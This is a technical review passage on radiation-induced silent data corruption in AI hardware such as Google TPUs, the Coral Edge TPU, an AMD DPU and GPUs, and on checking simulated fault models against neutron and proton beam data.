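Trillium survived the dose it would receive in a five-year mission, about 750 rad. The HBM tests began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, equivalent to 13 years in orbit. Everything else still worked at 15,000 rad, and the dose caused no permanent failure. Only one chip received that dose, so the test provides little evidence of how much chips vary.

Google has since begun testing TPUs in orbit, on a prototype satellite built with the company Planet (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). At the end of October, Beals reported the first AI response from a data-centre TPU in orbit (2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). According to Stanciuc (2026, *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*), the satellite carries four TPUs but has only enough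 power to run one at a time, for about 20 minutes. At the start of November, the radiation tests had not yet begun. If the chips keep working, Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027.

The prototype is unlikely to measure the SDC rate precisely. If it runs one TPU for 20 minutes on each of 15 orbits a day, or five hours a day in total, we would expect about two SDCs a year. If we observed two in a year, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of that to more than three times as high.

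### Convolutions on the Coral Edge TPU

Google's Coral Edge TPU is a two-watt accelerator for small devices. It connects to a host computer by USB and calculates in 8-bit integers on a systolic array. Its input buffers have no ECC. Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, tested four of these TPUs for 241 hours at ChipIr, with a total fluence of 3.41 × 10¹² neutrons per square centimetre. The host, a Raspberry Pi, was outside the beam.

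The experiments began with single convolutions, whose cross sections for silent data corruption ranged from 0.5 to 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ cm². The cross section grew with the size of the input, because a larger input occupies more of the chip. Depthwise convolutions, which filter each colour channel separately, had nearly three times the cross section of standard ones at the same input size.

The errors were much milder than on GPUs. Depending on the configuration, 52% to 74% of SDCs changed only one element of the output. In 91% of SDCs, the wrong value differed from the right one by 1. Larger errors were powers of two, as a single flipped bit would produce.

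These results rule out random bit flips in the 8-bit output as a fault model for this chip. Only the lowest of the eight bits changes the value by 1 when flipped, so random flips would produce such an error 12.5% of the time. A better explanation is that most errors arise earlier and shrink when the hardware rounds the sum to 8 bits. The standard convolutions used 40×40 filters, so each output was the sum of 1,600 products, and one wrong product usually changes such a sum only slightly. Filters in real networks are often 3×3, and with few input channels a single wrong product would matter much more, so the 91% may not apply to every layer of a real network.

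Rech Junior and colleagues also tested the chips with thermal neutrons, slow neutrons that can cause upsets by reacting with boron in the chip. They report a cross section for convolutions about five times smaller than with fast neutrons, but the input was 256×256 under thermal neutrons and 500×500 under fast ones. In depthwise convolutions, the same change in size nearly tripled the cross section, so the effect of neutron energy alone may be closer to a factor of two. The two object detectors tested in both beams ran the same workload in each, and their cross sections were 23 and 36 times smaller with thermal neutrons.

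### Whole networks on the Coral

Complete networks had far larger SDC cross sections than single convolutions, but most of the errors were harmless. These are the results for the four networks that Google supplies, in units of 10⁻⁹ cm²:

| Network | Task | All SDCs | Critical share | Critical SDCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | classification | 18.1 | 0.06% | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | classification | 16.8 | 0.11% | 0.02 |
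| MobileNet V2 | detection | 55.1 | 0.69% | 0.38 |
| MobileDet | detection | 54.9 | 4.73% | 2.6 |

For a classifier, an error is critical only if it changes which of the 1,000 classes scores highest. For a detector, Rech Junior and colleagues also counted a change in the number of objects, or a box that overlapped the correct one by less than half, so detectors have more ways to fail. MobileNet and MobileDet had almost the same total cross section, but MobileDet had about seven times as many critical errors. The team suggests that MobileDet has more critical errors because it has half as many output values, so each one matters more.

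The critical shares for the two classifiers are probably based on very few critical errors. If the team divided the fluence equally among its 16 workloads, ResNet-50 had roughly 3,600 SDCs, four of them critical, and Inception had two or three critical SDCs.

Crashes and hangs were rare on the Coral, with cross sections of 0.2 to 0.6 × 10⁻⁹ cm², whereas in the GPU tests they outnumbered silent errors. This difference is at least partly because the Coral's host and drivers were outside the beam. A product whose host is also exposed to radiation would crash more often.

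### Vision transformers on the Coral

*Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) tested six vision transformers for 266 hours at ChipIr, along with separate parts of them. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, a step called patch embedding. Its layers then use attention, which lets each patch draw on information from all the others. Each layer has several attention "heads" that work in parallel.

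A network with 16 heads per layer had 5.3 times the SDC rate of one with eight. Coelho and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number of heads, because doubling the width of a single head made little difference. But the 16-head network also had wider heads and larger patches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of heads. A network that uses convolutions to create its patches had the lowest rate, and the eight-head network without convolutions had 1.7 times that rate.

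Few of the errors changed the class, and when one did, the right class was still among the top five. To find out where the critical errors came from, the team ran four parts of the network separately in the beam, saved their wrong outputs, and then fed these into the complete network outside the beam. Attention layers had the highest SDC rate, but their errors rarely caused a misclassification, while about 15% to 20% of the errors in patch embedding caused one. Patch embedding runs only once and takes little time, so computing it twice and comparing the results would guard against these errors with little extra computation.

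The size of the initial error didn't predict whether the class would change. Errors that changed the class were, on average, about as large as those that didn't when they left the faulty part of the network. A fault model that reproduces only the size of the errors could therefore get the misclassification rate wrong.

The SDC rates may count some strikes more than once. In *Dependable Edge Tensor Processing Units for Space*, Garrett, Roffe and George exposed Coral chips to neutrons at LANSCE and found that upsets in the on-chip memory, which stores the model's weights, persisted and accumulated across inferences. Coelho and colleagues describe loading the model once and then running image after image, without reloading it after an error. If they counted every wrong output, one flipped weight could be counted as many SDCs. Garrett and colleagues suggest reloading the weights regularly, or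 running a few images with known answers and reloading only when an answer is wrong.

Published exposure times also need checking. Coelho and colleagues report the equivalent of more than 258 billion years of exposure to natural neutrons. The facility's summary, *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing* (de Laune, 2025), gives both 250 million and 258 billion years. The flux and beam time give 258 billion hours, or about 29 million years.

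### AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit under neutrons

AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU) runs on an FPGA, so it is vulnerable to configuration upsets. In *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation*, Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues (2021) ran ResNet-50 on a DPU at ChipIr for about three hours, exposing it to a fluence of 5.5 × 10¹⁰ neutrons per square centimetre. The DPU ran on a Zynq UltraScale+ FPGA, whose processor cores ran Linux.

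| Result | Runs | Share | Cross section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,964 | 50.3% | |
| Scores changed, class correct | 2,886 | 48.9% | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ cm² |
| Wrong class | 46 | 0.8% | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² |

These add up to 5,896 runs, rather than the 5,985 that Memon and colleagues cite.

The processor's caches and related memories had 390 upsets, but neither Linux nor the application crashed. Interleaving and ECC or parity checks protected these memories but not the programmable logic. Agiakatsikas and colleagues used earlier measurements of each bit's sensitivity to estimate that each 1.7-second run added an average of 0.14 upsets to the configuration memory and 0.55 to the data memory.

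At those rates, about 4,100 upsets occurred during the runs, plus around 15 each time the board restarted. Dividing the 46 wrong classes by this total suggests that about 1% of upsets changed a class. The paper instead reports the share of runs with a wrong class, less than 0.78%, and treats every run as containing at least one upset.

The board restarted only after a misclassification or a timeout, and nothing repaired the configuration in between. If misclassifications caused all the restarts, an average of 128 runs passed between restarts, enough for about 18 configuration upsets to accumulate. One upset that slightly altered the scores could affect every run until the next restart, so the 2,886 tolerable errors may come from far fewer upsets. The paper's 95% interval for these errors, about 4% either way, is therefore much too narrow.

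The 46 misclassifications are more likely to be separate events, because each one triggered a restart. Some may still have needed several upsets to accumulate, which would almost never happen at natural flux.

### A spiking network that keeps learning

Nijsink and colleagues' spiking network can adjust its weights while it runs, which might repair some of the damage from flipped bits. To measure the upset rate, they switched learning off so that only the beam could change the weights. They counted 492 flips after exposure to 1.18 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre, which gives a 95% interval for the cross section of about 3.8 to 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ cm².

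The beam tests don't show whether learning helps. In runs of about 20 minutes, accuracy stayed near 82% with and without learning, but a run that short flips only about one of the bits the network uses. In the four-hour runs, learning was always on because the team didn't have enough beam time to test both versions. Both sudden drops in accuracy happened with learning on.

The evidence that learning helps comes from simulations that used the measured upset rate. Nijsink and colleagues alternated periods of simulated radiation with one round of learning on the training images. Learning made little difference when each period represented 20 hours in the beam. With 120-hour periods, accuracy could fall early on with or without learning, but the learning version tended to stabilise and stay more accurate later. About 365 of the 10,240 bits in use flip in each 120-hour period, which corresponds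 to some 17 million years at sea level.

Learning needed 21% more lookup tables and 11% more flip-flops but no extra memory. Triplicating the memory would have increased it from 36 to 108 kilobytes, but voting among the three copies corrects a single wrong copy at once, while learning can only compensate gradually.

### Data-centre GPUs and language models

Little beam data is public for the GPUs that now run most large AI models, and no cross section appears to be available for NVIDIA's H100 or its successors. Gupta and colleagues say NVIDIA measures failure rates for its manufacturing processes and provides them to customers, but these rates don't show how often faults change a network's output.

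*Response of HPC hardware to neutron radiation at the dawn of exascale* describes tests of a slightly older generation of GPUs, the A100, V100 and T4, with neutrons from two radioactive sources, californium-252 and americium-beryllium. Most of those neutrons have energies of only a few MeV, so the results don't directly give the cross section above 10 MeV needed to calculate an error rate from the usual sea-level flux.

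Records from working data centres can partly fill the gap. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) analysed errors from 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs over 11.7 million GPU-hours and found that the H100's memory was less resilient than the A100's. But such records also include errors from defects and wear, and only those that the hardware or software detected.

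Google's transformer test on Trillium seems to be the closest public result for language models. The paper doesn't report how often an error changed the model's text, so readers can't calculate a rate of wrong answers from it.

### Which figures can be compared

The following table lists the main cross sections with the event that each one counts:

| Device and workload | Particle | Event | Number | Cross section (10⁻⁹ cm²) |
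|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillium, transformer | protons | significant silent error | not given | 6.3 to 8.8 |
| Coral, ResNet-50 | neutrons | any change in the output | not given | 17 |
| Coral, ResNet-50 | neutrons | wrong class | not given | 0.02 |
| DPU, ResNet-50 | neutrons | run with any change in the output | 2,932 | 53 |
| DPU, ResNet-50 | neutrons | wrong class | 46 | 0.83 |
| Spiking network | neutrons | flipped bit in weight memory | 492 | 4.2 |

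The Coral and Trillium tests used different particles, networks and definitions of an error, so their results are almost useless for judging which chip is better made. The Coral's measured sensitivity was about twice that of Trillium, which does hundreds of times as much arithmetic per second. The figure for the spiking network counts every flipped bit, including those in the 96% of the weight memory that the network didn't use.

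The Coral and DPU rows for wrong classes are the most comparable, because both devices ran ResNet-50 at ChipIr. The DPU's cross section is about 45 times as large as the Coral's. The DPU is plausibly more vulnerable because it runs on an FPGA, whose configuration memory is a large extra target. The exact factor is unreliable, though, because the Coral figure is probably based on about four events and upsets had accumulated in the DPU.

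The share of SDCs that are critical is even harder to compare because it depends on how small a change the checker can detect. Recording every tiny difference adds tolerable errors to the count, which lowers the critical share. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) reports that about 4% of SDCs on GAP8, a small multicore chip, changed the class assigned to a handwritten digit. That is about 35 times the share for ResNet-50 on the Coral, but GAP8 could still have a lower rate of wrong answers if it has far fewer SDCs in total.

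Even two tests on the same family of chips can give different results. Memon and colleagues measured an interruption rate for Tensil on a Zynq UltraScale+ that would predict about 20 interruptions in the DPU test, which had none. The two tests used different particles, accelerators and software, and exposed different parts of the board to the beam. Finding out which of these differences mattered would require tests that change one at a time.

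Comparisons within one test avoid most of these problems because the chip, beam and checker stay the same. The finding that MobileDet has more critical errors than MobileNet on the Coral is therefore much more reliable than any ranking of the Coral against another device. The same is true of Libano and colleagues' comparison of number formats on one FPGA. Even then, the workloads have to handle lasting errors in the same way. An error in weights that stay on the chip can be repeated thousands of times, unless the network reloads the weights for each image.

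## Checking a simulated fault model against beam data

A beam test covers one network on one chip, and nobody has enough beam time to repeat it for every new network. Simulation can cover the rest, provided its fault model matches the beam results that are available.

### Three tests of agreement

The easiest test is to compare the proportion of each outcome in the beam test and the simulation. If 20% of the silent data corruptions (SDCs) in the beam test are critical, about 20% of the simulated SDCs should be too. The proportions have to exclude faults with no effect, because a beam test can't count those.

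A stricter test compares the number and arrangement of wrong outputs and the size of their errors. The strictest test compares absolute rates, so the simulation has to predict the cross section measured in the beam experiment.

A fault model can easily match beam data from one network for the wrong reasons. Suppose 5% of the SDCs caused by single bit flips are critical, and 45% of those caused by random values. An equal mix of the two would match a beam result of 25%, but some mix would match any result from 5% to 45%. Testing the same mix on a second network is a better check. If the two kinds of fault give 10% and 20% there, the equal mix predicts 15%, and no mix can explain a beam result of 30%. The match that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found for YOLOv3 in 2022 is open to this doubt, because it depends on an equal mix of four kinds of fault.

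Beam tests in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* show that comparing error patterns can reveal a flaw in a fault model. The tests ran loops of a single instruction on a K40 GPU with ECC on and saved the results. Among errors confined to one or two threads, about 77% of those in integer addition had one wrong bit. In the floating-point multiply-add, which makes up most of a neural network's computation, every such error had at least two. Judging by the published rates, there were only about eight of these multiply-add errors, so the true share with a single wrong bit could still be as high as 37%. Even at that share, a model that injects only single flips would not match the beam data.

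### Predicting the error rate

To predict a cross section, a researcher adds up the contributions of all the components:

predicted cross section = Σ_i (s_i · n_i · p_i)

Here s_i is the raw sensitivity of one bit in component i, which comes from a beam test or the manufacturer. The number of bits, n_i, comes from the design, and the propagation probability, p_i, comes from fault injection.

Take a memory of 8 million bits with a sensitivity of 10⁻¹⁵ cm² per bit, where 2% of upsets cause an error:

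10⁻¹⁵ × 8,000,000 × 0.02 = 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm²

The predicted cross section corresponds to about 2 FIT at sea level. Suppose the beam test measures 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², or about 10 FIT. The prediction is then too low by a factor of five and leaves 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² of the measured cross section unexplained.

### Looking for the missing factor of five

The gap between the predicted and measured cross-sections may be due to chance. If the beam figure comes from two events, its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 29 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², which includes the prediction. If it comes from 20 events, the interval runs from 4.9 to 12 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², which excludes the prediction, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

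The recorded fluence is worth checking next because an error in it affects every result. If the true fluence was five times the recorded one, all the cross sections will be five times too high. If a memory of known sensitivity in the same beam also shows five times as many flips as expected, the recorded fluence is probably wrong. The team should also check that it has not counted one lasting fault as several errors.

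If the exposure is right, simple arithmetic shows how much each of the other explanations would have to contribute:

| Explanation | What it would take to fill the gap | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted memories | 32 million more bits like the first 8 million | list all buffers, caches and instruction memories, then protect one and repeat the run |
| Control logic | 640,000 bits of the same sensitivity, even if every upset causes an error | look for wrong rows or blocks, and inject faults at RTL |
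| Multi-cell upsets | an error from 29% of them, if they make up 30% of strikes | look for flips at neighbouring cells, and inject clusters |

A chip with 50,000 control flip-flops of this sensitivity could account for at most 8% of the gap, so control logic alone could not explain it. The gap may also have several causes. The estimated propagation probability may be too low, for example because each injected fault lasted for one inference while real faults persisted through many.

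### A processor and an accelerator in one test

In a 2023 study from Kyoto University, *Reliability Exploration of System-on-Chip with Multi-bit-width Accelerator*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested the same design with both fault injection and neutrons. They put a small processor and a systolic-array accelerator on a flash-based FPGA to avoid configuration upsets, and ran three versions of the digit classifier LeNet-5 on it.

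They flipped every weight bit in turn and ran the same 100 images each time, for a total of 102 million classifications:

| Weights | Accuracy without faults | Weight bits | Images misclassified after a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 98.5% | 491,760 | 0.0008% |
| INT4 and INT8 | 95.4% | 246,480 | 0.045% |
| INT2, INT4 and INT8 | 90.3% | 285,900 | 0.072% |

Low-precision weights were far more fragile. Cheng and colleagues accounted for how long each weight stays in the accelerator's buffer and predicted 20 times as many errors for the second network as for the first, and nine times as many for the third.

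They also flipped bits in 15 control registers, which hold settings such as memory addresses and layer sizes. About half of these flips caused a misclassification, and about 40% stopped the accelerator from finishing. If all bits are equally likely to be upset, the relative risk is the number of bits times the propagation probability, which is about 230 for the registers and only 4 for all the INT8 weights. The injection results therefore pointed to the control registers and the low-precision weights as the weak points.

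For the neutron test, they used one board for each network and added protection in stages. The table adds up the three boards:

| Setup | Fluence (10⁷ per cm²) | Processor crashes | Critical accelerator errors | Tolerable accelerator errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.54 | 56 | 15 | 30 |
| Reset after each round of 100 images | 2.64 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Reset, with processor memories triplicated | 4.08 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
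| Reset, with processor memories and control registers triplicated | 2.81 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The main weak point was the processor's instruction and data memories, where the team had injected no faults. Triplicating them reduced crashes from six to none, even though the fluence was higher. If triplication had made no difference, the chance of all six crashes occurring in the earlier setup would have been about 0.4%.

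The large differences between the networks also disappeared in the beam test. Across all four setups, the three networks had seven, nine and eight critical accelerator errors. This is consistent with the injection results, because Cheng and colleagues traced only two misclassifications in the whole test to flipped weights or activations, so a twentyfold difference in errors from that cause hardly changes the total.

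The beam evidence for triplicating the control registers is weaker than the injection evidence. Accelerator errors of both kinds fell from ten to three with triplication, but the fluence was also lower, and a drop at least this large would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

The two experiments also counted errors differently. In the injection results, a flip that spoils one image in 100 counts as a 1% failure rate. In the beam results, a whole round of 100 images counts as one event even if only one image is spoiled.

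The absolute crash rates also seem too high for memory upsets to explain. The 56 crashes give a cross section of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ cm². The processor's two memories hold about a million bits, so even if every upset caused a crash, each bit would need a cross section of 1.2 × 10⁻¹² cm², about 75 times the value that Nijsink and colleagues measured for memory on a flash-based FPGA. The published fluence may be too low, or most crashes may have started outside the memories, though the effect of triplicating the memories makes the second explanation unlikely. An error in the fluence would not affect comparisons between the setups if it was the same for all of them.

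A fourth board used an FPGA with ordinary configuration memory, which is vulnerable to radiation upsets. In the three setups with resets, it had 28 critical accelerator errors, while the flash-based board running the same network had five at a slightly higher fluence. Configuration upsets probably account for most of the difference, so a fault model built for the flash-based board would predict this board's errors poorly.

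### Predictions for whole GPU programs

The broadest comparison on GPUs is *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, by Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021). They tested 15 programs, including two versions of the YOLO object detector, on NVIDIA's Kepler and Volta GPUs in 1,224 hours of neutron beam time.

To get the raw sensitivities, they put simple test programs in the beam, each of which repeated one operation, such as an addition or a multiply-add. They then injected more than 50,000 faults per GPU generation into the full programs to find the propagation probabilities. Finally, they scaled each prediction by how busy the program keeps the GPU:

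activity factor = share of thread slots in use × instructions completed per cycle

Most of the predicted SDC rates were within a factor of five of the measured ones, and 25 of the 38 predictions were too low. The team expected the model to underestimate some rates because the tested operations cover only about 70% of the instructions in these programs, and because the model leaves out schedulers and other hidden hardware. The model's predictions were least accurate for two programs that use the GPU inefficiently, probably because a larger share of their errors comes from managing threads and memory.

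A prediction that is off by a factor of five can be good enough for a rough failure rate but not for ranking networks. On the K40 without ECC, the prediction was 12 times too low for YOLOv2 and seven times too high for YOLOv3, so the predicted ratio between the two networks' failure rates was off by a factor of 84.

The paper's average differences, which range from 0.5 to about 10 times, make the method look more accurate than it is. The team counted overestimates as negative, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average. The two YOLO results, for example, would average only 2.5.

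Crashes and other detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs) were much harder to predict. This is how many times higher the measured DUE rate was than the prediction, on average:

| GPU | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| K40 | 120 | 629 |
| V100 | 60 | 46,700 |

On the V100, the team tested different programs with ECC on than with ECC off, so its two figures don't isolate the effect of ECC. Most DUEs apparently begin in hardware that the injector cannot reach, such as the scheduler or the connection to the host. A later beam study, *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* (Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues, 2022), also lists illegal memory accesses among the sources.

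The two-level study of the K40 had used nearly the same method. Its predicted SDC rates for four scientific programs fell within the 95% intervals of the beam results. This agreement is encouraging but not a strict test, because the intervals were wide, especially for a program with very few errors.

Its more instructive comparison is with ordinary injection of uniform single flips, which put two different programs among the five most vulnerable. The two highest propagation probabilities were almost equal, but the predicted error rates for those two programs differed by a factor of nearly 1.5. A program that keeps more of the chip busy gives particles more to hit, and a propagation probability doesn't account for this.

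### Arm processors

Comparisons on ordinary processors show the same pattern. *Demystifying Soft Error Assessment Strategies on ARM CPUs* (Chatzidimitriou, Bodmann and colleagues, 2019) compared neutron tests of an Arm Cortex-A9 with fault injection into a simulator that models the processor's main hardware units. The SDC rates could be very close, but the DUE rates differed considerably.

Bodmann, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Error Effects on Arm Microprocessors*, extended the comparison to a simpler processor, the Cortex-A5. They ran programs on both processors, with and without Linux, and injected more than 176,000 faults. Simulation again estimated SDC rates accurately but gave only a lower bound for DUEs.

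The A5 was a separate chip, while the A9 shared its chip with other components. Sharing a chip and running Linux both increased the DUE rate, but neither had much effect on SDCs. A fault in a shared component or the operating system can stop a program without corrupting its data.

These processors are also well suited to simulation because neither has ECC. Many of their silent errors therefore probably start as bit flips in caches and registers, which the simulator includes. On an accelerator with ECC, a larger share of the errors comes from logic, and a similar simulation would be harder to make accurate. The GPU predictions were also more accurate, on average, with ECC off.

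### Replaying upsets in an FPGA

An FPGA allows a closer check because a team can read its configuration memory during the beam test. The team records the position and time of each upset and the time of each failure. After the test, it injects the same upsets in the same order and checks which failures recur.

If a failure returns, the team has found a set of upsets that can cause it. The team can then remove them one at a time to see which are necessary. If the failure doesn't return, the cause may be a transient, a register outside the readable memory or a mistake in the log. The team also has to read the memory often. If it does so every ten seconds and an upset occurs every five, it will find about two new upsets per reading and won't know which came first.

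Replay tests whether injected faults have the same effects as faults caused by the beam, but it doesn't test the choice of faults, because they are taken from the beam data. Predicting new failures requires a fault model with the right mix of single-cell and multi-cell upsets. That mix can come from beam data, such as the multi-cell patterns of Pérez-Celis and colleagues. They combine statistics with injection to pick out the rarer events that upset many bits at once, in both block RAM and configuration memory.

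Separating these events also matters for the rate formula. If a test records 1,000 single upsets and five events that each flip 100 bits, dividing all 1,500 flipped bits by the fluence overstates the rate of single upsets by 50%. A simulation based on that rate would inject too many single flips and omit the five events most likely to defeat triplication or ECC.

Both experiments should also record the same kinds of evidence. Darvishi notes that earlier injection studies of the AXI bus did not measure signal delays. Their results therefore couldn't show whether wrong data came from a slow wire or from two wires joined by mistake.

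### A sound procedure

A team can avoid most of these problems by following five steps:

1. Fix the fault model before looking at the beam results for the network. Write down the components, kinds of fault, patterns and weights. Separate beam tests can supply the raw sensitivities, but adjusting the mix until the final results agree makes that agreement worthless.
2. Use the same workload and checker in both experiments. This includes the images, number format, software version and definition of an event. In the 2021 GPU study, two injection tools gave propagation probabilities that differed by 18% on average, and by a factor of 2.6 for one program. The team attributes much of this to the different compiler versions that the tools require.
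3. Decide how close the prediction has to be. A factor of two may be enough for a failure budget, while ranking two similar networks requires much more precision.
4. Include the uncertainty of both the prediction and the beam result.
5. Predict the results for a network that played no part in fitting the model, and then test it in the beam.

For a single component, the uncertainties in the fourth step combine approximately as follows:

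limits = ratio × e^(±1.96 · √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c))

The ratio is the measured cross section divided by the predicted one. The letters a, b and c are the numbers of events used to calculate the raw sensitivity, the propagation probability and the beam result, respectively. The formula works reasonably well if each count is at least ten and failures are a small share of the injections.

In the example with the missing factor of five, suppose the raw sensitivity comes from 100 upsets, the propagation probability from 40 failures in 2,000 injections, and the beam result from 25 errors. The 95% limits on the ratio are 2.9 and 8.6, so the model is clearly wrong. With only ten beam errors, the limits on any ratio would be about half and twice its value, so a model that was wrong by a factor of nearly two could still appear to agree with the beam data.

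These limits cover only random variation. Errors in the fluence add further uncertainty, but they largely cancel if the raw sensitivity and the final result come from the same beam with the same fluence measurement. Because they cancel, agreement between the two doesn't prove that the fluence was right.

### When the beam is the weaker reference

Beam tests have their own errors, so a disagreement with beam data doesn't always mean the simulation is wrong. Bodmann and colleagues expect fault injection to underestimate failure rates because it leaves out some hardware, and the beam to overestimate them because it also hits circuits around the chip. Rech reports two or three host failures per run at ChipIr even with boron shielding. If a team counts these as accelerator crashes, a simulation that correctly leaves out the host will appear to underestimate the crash rate.

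If both biases act in the expected directions, the true crash rate lies between the simulated and measured rates. This range is useful when the two rates are close, but on the K40 with ECC they differ by a factor of 629 on average. Moving the host out of the beam would lower the upper bound, and adding the missing hardware to the simulation would raise the lower bound.

The beam's other weakness is that it shows the outcome of a fault but not where the fault began. A team can partly overcome this by changing one component at a time, as Cheng and colleagues did when they triplicated first the processor memories and then the control registers. Fault injection can then test the suspected cause directly. However, each change needs enough beam time to produce a clear difference, and their test of the control registers had too little.

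Beam tests also cover few cases. Rech points out that a typical experiment uses one model, trained in one way on one dataset, with only a few images, and that any change means starting again. More hours with the same setup reduce the random error but don't show whether the fault model works for other setups. If a team has time to collect 100 errors, it may learn more by collecting 50 on each of two very different networks. The margin of error on each result grows from about 20% to about 30%, but the team can then fit the fault model to one network and test it on the other.
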